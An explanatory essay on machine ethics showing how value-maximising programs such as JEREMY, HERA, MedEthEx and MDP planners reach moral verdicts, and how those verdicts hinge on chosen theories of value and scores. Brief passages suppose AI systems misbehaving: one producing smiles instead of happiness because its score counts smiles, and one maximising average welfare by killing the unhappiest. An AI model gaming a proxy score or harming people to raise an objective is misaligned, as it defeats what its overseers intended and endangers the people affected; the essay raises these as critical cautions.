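# How machine moral verdicts depend on the theory of value and on the numbers assigned to outcomes

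## What a machine needs before it can compute a moral verdict

A moral verdict is a judgement that an option is permissible, forbidden or required. Some computer programs reach moral verdicts by putting a number on each possible outcome of each option, weighting the numbers by probability, and picking the option with the highest total. Such programs belong to machine ethics, a field in which computer scientists and moral philosophers try to design machines that behave acceptably towards people. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in what someone has to supply before it can start, such as the numbers and probabilities.

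A value-maximising machine of this kind needs a list of options. For each option it needs the possible outcomes, and a probability for each of those. It needs a utility score for every outcome, which is just the number the system assigns to it. Finally it needs a decision rule, the step that turns scored outcomes into a verdict. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, where

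expected value of an option = Σ (probability of an outcome × utility score of that outcome)

and the sum runs over everything the option might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walk on a day when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking an umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered in any weather, which scores 5. Leaving it at home scores 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. So taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take it.

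Choosing the option with the highest score does not by itself give a moral verdict. Someone must also hold that the scores measure what matters morally, and that a person ought to do whatever scores highest. The first claim comes from a theory of value and the second from a theory of right action.

### The right and the good

A theory of the right, or moral theory, is an account of which acts are right and why. A theory of value is an account of what makes outcomes good or bad. Hurka (2014) distinguishes the two in *Value Theory* with the case of someone who suffers pain in an unforeseeable accident. The pain is bad, but no one has acted wrongly, so its badness can't be a matter of right and wrong action.

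Consequentialist moral theories hold that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consequentialism leaves open which outcomes are good, so two consequentialists can disagree about almost every case. Hurka concludes that an instruction to bring about the best outcome has no content until someone adds a theory of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives a deliberately absurd example, the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. On a broad definition, even this theory is consequentialist, because it makes rightness depend only on consequences. A programmer could build a machine that applies it from the same parts as any other, and the program would run without errors.

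*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 machines with some ethical theory built in and found that nearly all the consequentialist ones used act utilitarianism. This theory holds that the right act is the available one that produces the greatest total of well-being minus ill-being, counting everyone equally. Rule utilitarianism instead applies that test to general rules and then judges acts by the rules. The hedonistic form of act utilitarianism adds that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, which is one theory of value among several.

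### JEREMY

All of this is easy to see in JEREMY, a small program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen built and described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which they started with because it was the theory that clearly tried to make ethics computable.

The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then picks one of five labels for what that person will feel:

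- very pleasurable (2)
- somewhat pleasurable (1)
- neither pleasurable nor displeasurable (0)
- somewhat displeasurable (-1)
- very displeasurable (-2)

The user also rates the likelihood as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user makes both choices for every person and every action. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the greatest net pleasure. If several actions tie, it displays them all, because they are equally correct under the theory.

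The model for this is Jeremy Bentham's procedure in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham listed seven circumstances that fix the value of a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, the chance of leading to more of the same, the chance of not leading to the opposite, and the number of people it reaches. JEREMY uses only intensity, certainty and the number of people. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the whole procedure before every moral judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most utilitarians since then have likewise treated greatest utility as the standard for whether an act is right, not as a method for making decisions, but a program like JEREMY uses it as the method.

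The general formula that the Andersons give for the theory restores one of the missing circumstances, duration:

total net pleasure = Σ over people (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose a care home has a minibus for one day. Option A is to take one resident to the sea, which she is very likely to enjoy very much. Option B is to take two other residents to a garden centre, which each of them is somewhat likely to enjoy somewhat. With duration measured in days, the scores are:

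A: 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6

B: (1 × 1 × 0.5) + (1 × 1 × 0.5) = 1.0

Option A wins. Under act utilitarianism that makes A required and B forbidden, however kindly anyone feels towards the garden centre.

JEREMY as built gives the same answer, but only because every duration here is one day, and multiplying by one changes nothing. If the garden-centre pair's enjoyment lasted a second day, the full formula would give B a score of 2.0 and reverse the verdict. JEREMY would still recommend the sea, because it has no entry for duration.

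### Which inputs are moral

Anderson and Anderson (2011), two of JEREMY's builders, make the main point in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*: "before doing the arithmetic, one needs to know what counts" as a good or bad consequence. The minibus case supports their remark, and it also contains moral assumptions that the remark doesn't point to.

We can roughly tell the two kinds of input apart by asking what would settle a disagreement about them. If two staff disagree about whether the resident will enjoy the sea, they can ask her or look at how she got on last time. If they disagree about whether her enjoyment is the only thing that matters, records of past outings won't settle it. The table applies this test to each part of the sum and adds one change that would alter the verdict.

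| Part of the sum | Factual question | Moral assumption | A change that alters the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the list | Who will feel something? | Whose feelings count | Count a driver who is very likely to be somewhat displeased at losing a day off for the seaside trip: A falls to 0.8, and B wins |
| Weight per person | None | Everyone's pleasure counts the same | Weight the pair's pleasure more than 1.6 times as heavily, perhaps because they seldom get out: B wins |
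| Intensity | How much will each person enjoy it? | Only pleasure counts, and a great pleasure is worth exactly two mild ones | Score only whether a resident has a good day: 0.8 against 1.0, and B wins |
| Duration | How long will the pleasure last? | Two days are worth twice as much as one | Let the pair's pleasure last two days: B wins |
| Probability | How likely is it? | Value shrinks in step with likelihood | Raise the chance for each of the pair above 0.8: B wins |
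| Addition | None | One person's gain can make up for another's loss | Compare the worst-off resident under each option, then the next worst-off: B wins, since it leaves one person with nothing where A leaves two |
| Choice of the highest | None | Only the best will do | Accept any option that scores at least 1.0: both are permissible |

The list of options is not in the table because it is hard to classify. What the home can do with a minibus is a matter of fact. But JEREMY compares only the options the user enters, and a user who leaves one out as unthinkable has made a moral judgment before the program runs.

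Probability seems the most factual of the inputs, and 0.8 is a rough estimate about the world, but whether to multiply by it depends on the moral theory. Classic utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, judges an act by its actual consequences, whereas JEREMY uses the likely ones. If the three residents' chances are independent, B would have turned out better than A on 15 days in 100, when the woman at the sea gets nothing out of it and at least one of the other two would have had a nice time. Someone who judges by actual consequences has to say that the home did the wrong thing on those days, though perhaps blamelessly. Someone who judges by expected consequences accepts the same numbers but says that the home did the right thing and was unlucky.

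Goldsmith and Burton (2017), in *Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners Is Important*, take a much narrower view of which decisions are moral. In a utilitarian analysis, they write, the moral decisions are how widely to extend the scope of utility and what values to assign to different kinds of lives, and everything else is descriptive. That list is enough for someone who has already accepted the utilitarian sum and only has to fill it in, but an auditor may well want to question the adding and the maximising too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts eleven distinct claims inside classic utilitarianism, among them that only pleasure and pain have value, that everyone counts equally, and that an act is right only if no alternative has better consequences. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a builder can give up one and keep the others. Such a change doesn't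 always affect the verdict. Ranking the minibus options by average pleasure instead of total pleasure would give the same order, since the same people exist either way.

Anderson and colleagues, who built JEREMY, concluded that its moral theory was consistent and complete and that they could make it practical. But most ethicists think the theory conflicts with intuition. It could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Correcting the pleasure estimates would not answer this objection, because the objection is to the theory itself. Anderson and colleagues moved on to a theory with several duties that can outweigh one another.

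### Three kinds of system

JEREMY is the simplest kind of value-maximising system, a program with hand-written scores. Anyone who wants to know why a great pleasure counts for 2 can find the line of code and ask the person who wrote it.

Planners are more elaborate, because they choose whole sequences of actions. Their standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each such step. The planner looks for a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what to do in each state at each time, with the greatest expected reward. The value V of being in state s at time t, when the policy picks action a, is

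V(s, t) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)]

where s′ ranges over the states that might come next, P is the probability of reaching each one and R is the reward for getting there. In words, it is the reward for the next step plus the value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possibilities. Goldsmith and Burton see a strong correspondence between this and a utilitarian analysis, since both aim at the greatest total expected utility over time.

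Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, work through a case about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin. The next delivery is two hours away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. He could instead take insulin from the house of a neighbour, Carla. If he does, both live with probability 0.6, Hal alone dies with probability 0.15, Carla alone dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death scores -10. Stealing at once then has an expected score of -5, compared with -8 for waiting an hour and then stealing, and -8.4 for waiting out both hours. A planner that maximised this score would therefore have Hal steal immediately. Scoring the theft itself at zero is also a moral assumption, since a penalty of more than 3.4 for stealing would make waiting out both hours the better policy. Kolker and colleagues built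 their planner to consult several moral theories rather than rely on one such sum.

The scores that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, gives to outcomes can be inferred from its choices, even if nobody wrote them down. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and had each model answer only which it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders because a model might favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a statistical model that treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The gap between two means, relative to the combined spread, predicts how often the language model picks one outcome over the other. If the means are one unit apart and the variances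 add up to one, the language model should pick the outcome with the higher mean about 84 per cent of the time.

The means serve as the utility scores. This is reasonable for the larger models because their preferences were orderly. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 per cent. A close fit shows that a single scale can summarise the choices, but it doesn't show whether a language model uses anything like that scale when someone asks it for a moral verdict.

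## Choosing the moral theory that turns values into verdicts

JEREMY and the planners reach a verdict by picking the option with the highest total score. Other moral theories treat the same scores differently. HERA, a software library for robots, makes the differences easy to see because it can run several rules on one description of a case. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) explains how the library works and applies it to three dilemmas.

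### How HERA describes and judges a case

A modeller first lists the actions open to the agent and the consequences that might follow. Each consequence either happens or doesn't, and the modeller writes an equation for what would bring it about. If a bystander can divert a trolley onto a side track, the equation for "the person on the side track dies" is "the bystander throws the switch". The modeller then gives actions and consequences whole-number utility scores, and lists what the agent intends by each action. The basic model has no probabilities, and the equations determine every consequence once the agent acts.

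The software also uses the equations to identify causes. It counts one event as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To check this, it switches the first event off, keeps the other equations the same and recalculates.

HERA's utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total score. Its Pareto principle permits an option unless some alternative dominates it. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones, and is better in at least one respect.

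The principle of double effect has its roots in Catholic theology, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes, and it deals with actions that do both good and harm. HERA's version permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
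5. The scores of everything the act causes add up to more than zero.

### Three cases and their verdicts

In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one person. The one death scores −1 and the five deaths score −5, while survival scores +1 for the one and +5 for the five. Throwing the switch totals −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining totals 1 − 5 = −4. The bystander who throws the switch intends to save the five.

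In the boat case, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, that person dies and the other three live. Otherwise all four drown. The biggest person's death scores −1 and the other three deaths together score −3, again with matching positive scores for survival. Throwing the person overboard totals −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining totals −1 − 3 = −4. The crew intend to save the three.

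In the lying case, a care robot has to get Mr Smith, who is elderly and very unmotivated, to exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. He believes it, starts exercising and becomes healthy, which is all the robot intends. His false belief scores −1, his health 5 and ill health −5, so lying totals 4 and refraining −5.

| Principle | Trolley: throw switch | Trolley: refrain | Boat: throw person | Boat: refrain | Lying: lie | Lying: refrain |
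|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

So on one set of scores the robot must lie, may lie, or must not lie.

The Pareto principle permits both options in the trolley case because each one kills somebody who would live under the other. In the lying case, Mr Smith loses a true belief under one option and his health under the other, so again neither dominates. The boat case differs because the biggest person drowns whatever the crew do, so throwing that person overboard saves three people and makes nothing worse.

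Double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means by which Mr Smith gets healthy. The death on the side track is not a means of saving the five, since they would survive even if the side track were empty.

Double effect permits throwing the biggest person off the sinking boat, which may be surprising. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw doesn't count as a cause of the death, because the person would have drowned anyway. Suppose instead that a helicopter could have rescued only the biggest person. Throwing that person overboard would then cause the death, but the death still wouldn't be a means to anything, because losing the weight keeps the boat afloat. The scores would add up to 2, and HERA would still permit the throw. A modeller could change the verdict by listing "a person goes overboard" as a bad consequence in its own right. Double effect would then forbid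 the throw, because that bad consequence is the means of keeping the boat afloat.

The "not applicable" entries are also open to question. Lindner and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to apply double effect to refraining, because refraining causes nothing in these models, but elsewhere in their discussion they call refraining permissible in the trolley and lying cases. Read literally, the five conditions would forbid it. An agent who refrains intends no good consequence, and with no consequences to score, the total is zero, while the conditions require more than zero. On that reading, the care robot has no permissible option.

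### What each rule takes from the scores

Suppose the person on the side track scores 6 instead of 1, as might happen if the modeller counted years of life instead of lives. Throwing the switch now totals −6 + 5 = −1 and refraining totals 6 − 5 = 1, so the utilitarian principle reverses its verdict. Double effect now forbids throwing the switch, because the consequences of doing so add up to less than zero. The Pareto principle still permits both, because it depends only on which consequences are good and which are bad, not on the size of the numbers.

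The utilitarian principle depends on the magnitudes of the scores and ignores how a consequence came about or what anyone intended. Double effect uses the signs of the scores, along with causes and intentions, and needs magnitudes only for one sum, which it compares with zero. The utilitarian principle instead compares totals between options. If the trolley case also included a brake that would stop the trolley and kill nobody, the utilitarian and Pareto principles would both forbid throwing the switch, since braking is better. Oddly, HERA's version of double effect would still permit it, because saving five and killing one adds up to 4, which is above zero.

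A builder who distrusts the exact numbers might prefer the Pareto principle, but it gives no guidance in two of the three dilemmas, and these are the hard ones. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which people found cases morally difficult exactly where the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed. They argue for using several principles together rather than choosing the best one. More people are likely to accept a plan that is permissible under several principles, they say, and the robot can hesitate and ask a human when the principles conflict.

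Some moral theories need information that a total of good and bad consequences doesn't contain. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds to HERA Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. To apply it, the software has to check whether a particular person is being used as a means and whether that person also counts as an end.

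### Several duties instead of one total

JEREMY's theory permits sacrificing one person to save five. It also has trouble with desert, because it judges acts only by their future consequences, and what people deserve depends on what they did in the past. But a theory based only on rights and justice can leave out consequences that matter. The Andersons therefore turned to the list of prima facie duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross defended in 1930. These are obligations that a person should try to meet unless a stronger obligation overrides them.

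Ross left no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger when two of them conflict. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen used a program called MedEthEx to try to learn one from examples. It deals with a single kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm, and to do good. For each action, a number from −2 to 2 records how far it violates or satisfies each duty.

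This scheme allowed 18 possible cases. The program trained on four of them, using answers that its builders believed ethicists agreed on, and found a rule that gave the accepted answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a large benefit. If a patient refuses an injection because of an irrational fear of needles, the worker should try again if going without it would do harm, but not if the patient would only miss a small benefit. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the worker should accept it even if harm will follow.

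Under the program's rule, no amount of lost benefit outweighs full autonomy, and a slight harm counts where a slight loss of benefit doesn't, so the rule isn't a weighted sum. Someone still has to decide whether a lost benefit rates −1 or −2. The program learns how to weigh these ratings from ethicists' judgements about cases. The builders chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields, so the 14 correct answers are weak evidence that the method would work where ethicists disagree and the program has no agreed answers to learn from.

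### Writing any theory as a utility function

One could reply that the choice of moral theory is harmless, because a builder can express any theory as a utility function and then maximise it.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a utility function can represent any preferences an AI agent has among outcomes, as long as they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Hibbard takes an outcome to be the whole history of what the agent did and observed, so a broken rule is part of the outcome. The function can then score each history by how many rules the agent broke and how serious they were. When every option breaks some rule, the scores determine which to choose.

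Hibbard's example is a robot police officer that sees a hitman aim at a victim. The First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, so the robot may neither shoot nor stand by. Hibbard instead scores nine possible outcomes between 0 and 1 and multiplies each score by the outcome's probability. Shooting gets 0.764 and holding fire gets 0.36, so the robot shoots.

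The utility function resolves the conflict in Asimov's law only because someone has already decided that the hitman's life counts for less. Keeping the victim unhurt is worth 0.8, while keeping the hitman unhurt is worth 0.2. If each were worth 0.5, with a wound still half as bad as a death, shooting would score about 0.55 and holding fire 0.60, so the robot would let the hitman fire.

Philosophers call the same move consequentialising. In 1993, James Dreier described how to do it by counting whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. A theory that forbids breaking promises then becomes one on which a broken promise is a bad outcome. This requires a broad notion of outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including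 the act itself.

Absolute prohibitions need extreme scores. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, an instruction to each agent to assign infinite disvalue to its own lies. If a machine multiplies scores by probabilities, any option with even a one-in-a-billion chance of a lie would then score minus infinity, the same as an option that makes a lie nearly certain. Dreier's alternative is to compare options on the forbidden feature first, and on everything else only to break ties. This distinguishes small risks from large ones, but no benefit, however large, could justify the slightest increase in the chance of a lie.

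### Whose outcome is it?

The word "own" in "its own lies" matters. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking a promise each only by breaking one of his. Most people think he should keep his promise. But if every broken promise scores −1, keeping it totals −2 and breaking it totals −1, so by this scoring he should break it. Making all broken promises worse by the same factor doesn't change the verdict, since two will always be worse than one.

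The usual solution is agent-relative value, which lets the ranking of outcomes differ from one agent to another. In Abe's ranking, his own broken promise might score −3 and each promise broken by someone else −1. Keeping his promise then totals −2 and breaking it totals −3, so he should keep it. A bystander's ranking can still count all three promises equally.

Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, shows why no single ranking of outcomes shared by everyone can match the usual moral judgements about torture. Suppose I could torture one person to prevent the torture of two others. A shared ranking could rule this out by counting torture that prevents two tortures as more than twice as bad as ordinary torture. But suppose you could stop me. On the usual view, I shouldn't torture the one, but you shouldn't stop me, because two people would then be tortured instead of one. A shared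 ranking would have to place the outcome in which you stop me above the one in which I go ahead to support the first judgement, and below it to support the second. Separate rankings for you and me allow both judgements.

Allowing people to favour themselves makes the theory more complicated still. Say you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your moderate pain, while two strangers with the same pain need only one each. Common sense says you may keep them or give them away. Douglas Portmore, a leading defender of consequentialising, describes a theory that allows this by ranking outcomes twice. One ranking counts only other people's well-being, and the other counts everyone's but multiplies yours by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. With one unit for each person relieved, giving the painkillers away scores higher on the first ranking, by 2 to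 0, and keeping them scores higher on the second, by 10 to 2, so you may do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the number ten looks arbitrary. Because the theory needs two rankings, it also no longer uses a single utility function of Hibbard's kind.

### Theories that resist

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories can't be consequentialised. He defines consequentialism as the view that an act is right exactly when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative's, on a single complete ranking of possible worlds. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

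One of them is agent neutrality, which means that agents faced with the same possible outcomes all have the same right options. Abe's case violates it. Brown considers letting each agent have its own ranking of outcomes, but objects that this gives up the idea of a single good that everyone should maximise. That objection matters less to someone building one robot, because the robot can have its own ranking.

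Another condition is that every choice includes at least one right option. HERA violates this condition when Lindner and colleagues model a robot that is unsure what people value. In one of their models, the robot must either kill three people or bake a cake, and both are bad. Double effect forbids both, while under a utility function baking the cake would be right. Hibbard would count always having a right option as a strength of utility functions, and Brown, who finds moral dilemmas implausible, also thinks it is correct that consequentialism rules them out. But a robot that can report that every option is wrong has a reason to stop and ask someone.

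Brown's remaining condition is dominance, which he defines differently from HERA. If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y can't be right in any other choice where x is available. A theory that accepts any option worth at least 80 per cent of the best one breaks this condition. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the option worth 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the cut-off falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, although the option worth 100 is still available.

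Fixed scores for outcomes can't reproduce Pareto rules either. Suppose option X gives Ann 2 units of well-being, Y gives Ben 1 and Z gives Ann 1, and that nobody can compare Ann's well-being with Ben's. With all three available, X beats Z, so Z is wrong while X and Y are right. Without X, nothing beats Z, so Y and Z are both right. The first choice requires Y to score higher than Z, but the second requires them to score the same. HERA's Pareto principle has the same structure, so at least one of HERA's three principles can't be a utility function over outcomes if each outcome keeps its score from one choice to the next.

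A programmer could let the score of Z depend on which other options were available, and Hibbard's histories might even record those options. But before scoring Z, the function would have to check whether any of them dominates it, which means applying the Pareto principle.

### The moral work moves into the scores

The same worry applies to theories that are easy to consequentialise. The simplest method is to rank the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. This reproduces the theory's verdicts wherever a consistent ranking exists, but one must already know the verdicts to construct the ranking.

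Critics add that the ranking of outcomes depends on the moral judgement it was supposed to explain. Ross held that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, and not the other way round. Cullity makes this objection to agent-relative value, arguing that we can understand "better relative to me" only as meaning that it is fitting for me to prefer the outcome. But it is fitting for me to prefer the outcome in which I don't torture because I have strong reasons not to torture.

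Defenders reply that people bear a special responsibility for their own actions, which gives Abe an independent reason to care more about his promise than about Bert's. That is a fair answer for Abe, but defenders need a new argument for each theory. Others consequentialise without claiming to explain anything. Seth Lazar does it to a non-consequentialist theory purely so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is incomplete. This is probably the best reason for a builder to do the same, but it applies only once the builder has chosen a theory.

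Two moral theories that give the same verdicts can still lead to machines that work differently. *Accounting for Context* (2026) points out that different ethical theories need different algorithms, and that consequentialist ones do badly when computing resources are short. The theories can also differ in what they let a machine explain. HERA's robot can tell a user that lying is forbidden because it would use a bad means, whereas a low total value doesn't identify which consideration was decisive. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that when a machine learns from several reward functions, one for each ethical value, we can at least talk about different moral reasons for an action.

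A builder who wanted a utility function to give double effect's verdict on the care robot would have to score Mr Smith's false belief below −10 when it is the means to his health, but could leave it at −1 when it is only a side effect. The belief is the same in both cases, so the builder's only reason to score it differently would be that they already accept something like double effect.

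## Choosing what counts as a good outcome

Lindner and colleagues write that HERA's utilitarian principle "presupposes some theory of what is good". Act utilitarianism limits the choice of theory by assuming welfarism, the view that only the well-being of individuals makes an outcome good or bad. But philosophers disagree about what well-being is, and even those who agree about that can disagree about how to add it up.

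### Three theories of well-being

Hedonism holds that a person's well-being is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Desire theories hold that people do well to the extent that they get what they want, even if they don't enjoy it or never learn that they got it. Objective-list theories hold that several things, usually including happiness, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them.

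The three theories give the same verdict in most cases, since people mostly want what they enjoy, and objective goods such as friendship are usually pleasant. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) describes an exception, in which a monk fasts for two weeks to pursue a higher calling. A machine that scored only feelings would probably count the fast as two weeks of hunger and try to cut it short. If it scored desires, it would help the monk finish. If it used an objective list, its verdict would depend on whether the list included spiritual achievement and how much weight that had against health.

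The theories also require different measurements. A hedonist machine has to measure how strong each feeling is and how long it lasts. JEREMY asks its user to pick a label for the strength, but a machine working alone would need some outward sign. In a 2002 book, Hibbard proposed programming superintelligent AI to maximise human happiness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts the worry that such an AI might judge its success by the number of smiling faces it saw. Hibbard and others replied that a machine that reduced happiness to smiles would hardly be intelligent. That reply misses part of the problem, because an intelligent machine could distinguish smiles from happiness and still produce smiles if its score counted them.

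A machine that scores desire satisfaction needs to know what people want, how strongly they want it, and whether they got it. Whether they got it often depends on facts outside their minds. On this theory, someone who wants a faithful spouse and has an unfaithful one is worse off, however happy the marriage feels, so even a perfect brain scanner wouldn't give the machine all the information it needs. The machine also needs a rule about which desires count, since a smoker may want a cigarette and wish not to want it. Most versions of the theory count idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. Preferences can be idealised in more than one way, and the results can differ significantly, as the Center on Long-Term Risk essay acknowledges.

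A machine that uses an objective-list theory has to check each item separately, for example whether a belief is true or a friendship is genuine. Somebody also has to write the list, because no measurement of the person will supply it.

### The false belief in HERA's lying case

HERA's care robot gets Mr Smith to exercise by lying to him, and its modellers scored his false belief at −1 and his health at 5. For a hedonist, neither is good or bad in itself. The 5 could represent years of feeling well. But if Mr Smith never discovers the lie, the −1 may not represent any unpleasant feeling, and any worry about the junkyard should have its own score.

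The choice of scoring can change the verdict when the robot has another option. Suppose it could truthfully say that Mr Smith's daughter would be delighted if he exercised, and that this would work as well as the lie and leave him feeling the same. On HERA's scores the truth totals 5 and the lie 4, so the utilitarian principle forbids the lie. A hedonist scoring gives a tie, so the robot may do either.

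Lindner and colleagues deliberately assigned the −1 to Mr Smith's false belief. They note that some consequentialists think lying is wrong because false beliefs are bad, and that a modeller who disagrees could assign the −1 to the act of lying instead. The two scorings differ if Mr Smith doesn't believe the story, because the robot has still lied but he has no false belief.

On a desire theory, the score depends on what Mr Smith wants. Suppose his desire to be healthy has a strength of 2 and his desire that his carers not deceive him has a strength of 3. Lying satisfies the first desire and frustrates the second, for a total of 2 − 3 = −1. Not lying does the reverse, for a total of −2 + 3 = 1, so the robot should not lie, even if Mr Smith would never find out.

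### Lives or years of life

The trolley case avoids these disputes, since death is bad on all three theories, at least for people with good lives ahead of them. HERA's modellers scored it by counting deaths. Suppose, though, that the person on the side track has 70 years left to live and each of the five on the main track has 10. Throwing the switch kills one person to save five, but it also loses 70 years of life to save 50, so a machine that counts years would leave the switch alone.

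Both units are used in practice. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) contrasts the value of a statistical life, which assigns the same figure to each death prevented, with the quality-adjusted life-year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. Adjusting for health can reverse the verdict again. If an assessor rates the health of the person on the side track at 0.7, that person's 70 years count as 49, and the machine should throw the switch.

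More data about the six people would not settle whether to count the years of life saved. Supporters of counting years argue that everyone dies eventually, so a rescue is worth only the time it adds. Opponents argue that each of the six has one life to lose, and that adjusting years for quality makes killing a disabled person count as less bad than killing someone without a disability.

### Priority to the worse off

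A total ignores how welfare is distributed. Suppose a machine must choose between two policies for two people. The first leaves them with welfare levels of 9 and 1, and the second with 5 and 4. The first has the higher total, 10 against 9. But if the machine adds up the square roots of the levels instead, the first policy scores 3 + 1 = 4 and the second about 2.24 + 2 = 4.24, so the machine chooses the second.

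Taking the square root gives priority to the worse off, as in the view philosophers call prioritarianism. Raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one point to the total, and so does raising someone from 4 to 9, so a gain of 3 for the worse-off person counts as much as a gain of 5 for the better-off one. Under a more extreme rule, associated with John Rawls, only the worst-off person counts, and the second policy also wins, by 4 to 1.

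A square root in a program can express either a factual claim or a moral one. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) discusses social welfare functions, which score outcomes for a whole society, and points out that simply summing everyone's consumption amounts to maximising economic efficiency without regard to distribution. If the 9 and the 1 were amounts of money, taking square roots could express the factual claim that an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and a plain utilitarian would agree. But the levels here already measure welfare, so the root expresses the moral claim that a unit of welfare matters more when it goes to someone who has little of it. An auditor who finds the root in the code needs to ask which claim the programmers intended.

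The ranking also depends on when the program takes the root. Suppose a third policy tosses a fair coin to decide which person gets 9 and which gets 1. Each then has an expected level of 5. If the program averages first and takes roots afterwards, the coin toss scores about 4.47, higher than the even policy's 4.24. If it takes roots first, the toss scores 4 however the coin lands, and ranks below the even policy. The first method gives priority to people with poor prospects, and the second to people who end up badly off.

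### Total or average

Total and average well-being rank options the same way as long as the same people exist whatever happens, but they can rank them differently when a choice affects how many people there are. For example, twenty people at level 5 have a higher total than ten people at level 8 (100 against 80) but a lower average (5 against 8).

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI powerful enough to redistribute consumption and control the size of the population. If it maximised total welfare, it would create as many people as possible with lives barely worth living, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. An AI that maximised average welfare would keep the population small, by means that could include "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". For example, killing the unhappiest member of a group with welfare levels of 8, 8 and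 2 raises the average from 6 to 8. A builder could block this by averaging over everyone who ever lives, so that a victim's shortened life still counts.

The paper treats total, average and Rawlsian welfare as extreme cases of a single function with two parameters, one for aversion to inequality and one for population size. A formula that behaves in this way is

score = N^ν × (average of c^μ)^(1/μ)

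where N is the number of people, c is each person's level, ν runs from 0 to 1, and μ is any number up to 1 except 0. With μ at 1, setting ν to 1 gives the total and setting it to 0 gives the average. As μ falls, the worst-off people count for more, until in the limit only the very worst off matters. In the two-person case above, the even policy wins once μ is below about 0.74. In the population case the larger group wins once ν is above about 0.68. Few people have an opinion about whether ν should be 0.6 or 0.7, but a machine that used this formula to choose between the two populations would need one.

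### Whose good counts

For all these sums, someone has to choose which individuals to include. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares formal versions of utilitarianism, including one from the computer scientist James Gips that makes this choice explicit by multiplying each agent's utility by a weight. Equal weights give the ordinary total, and a weight of zero leaves an agent out.

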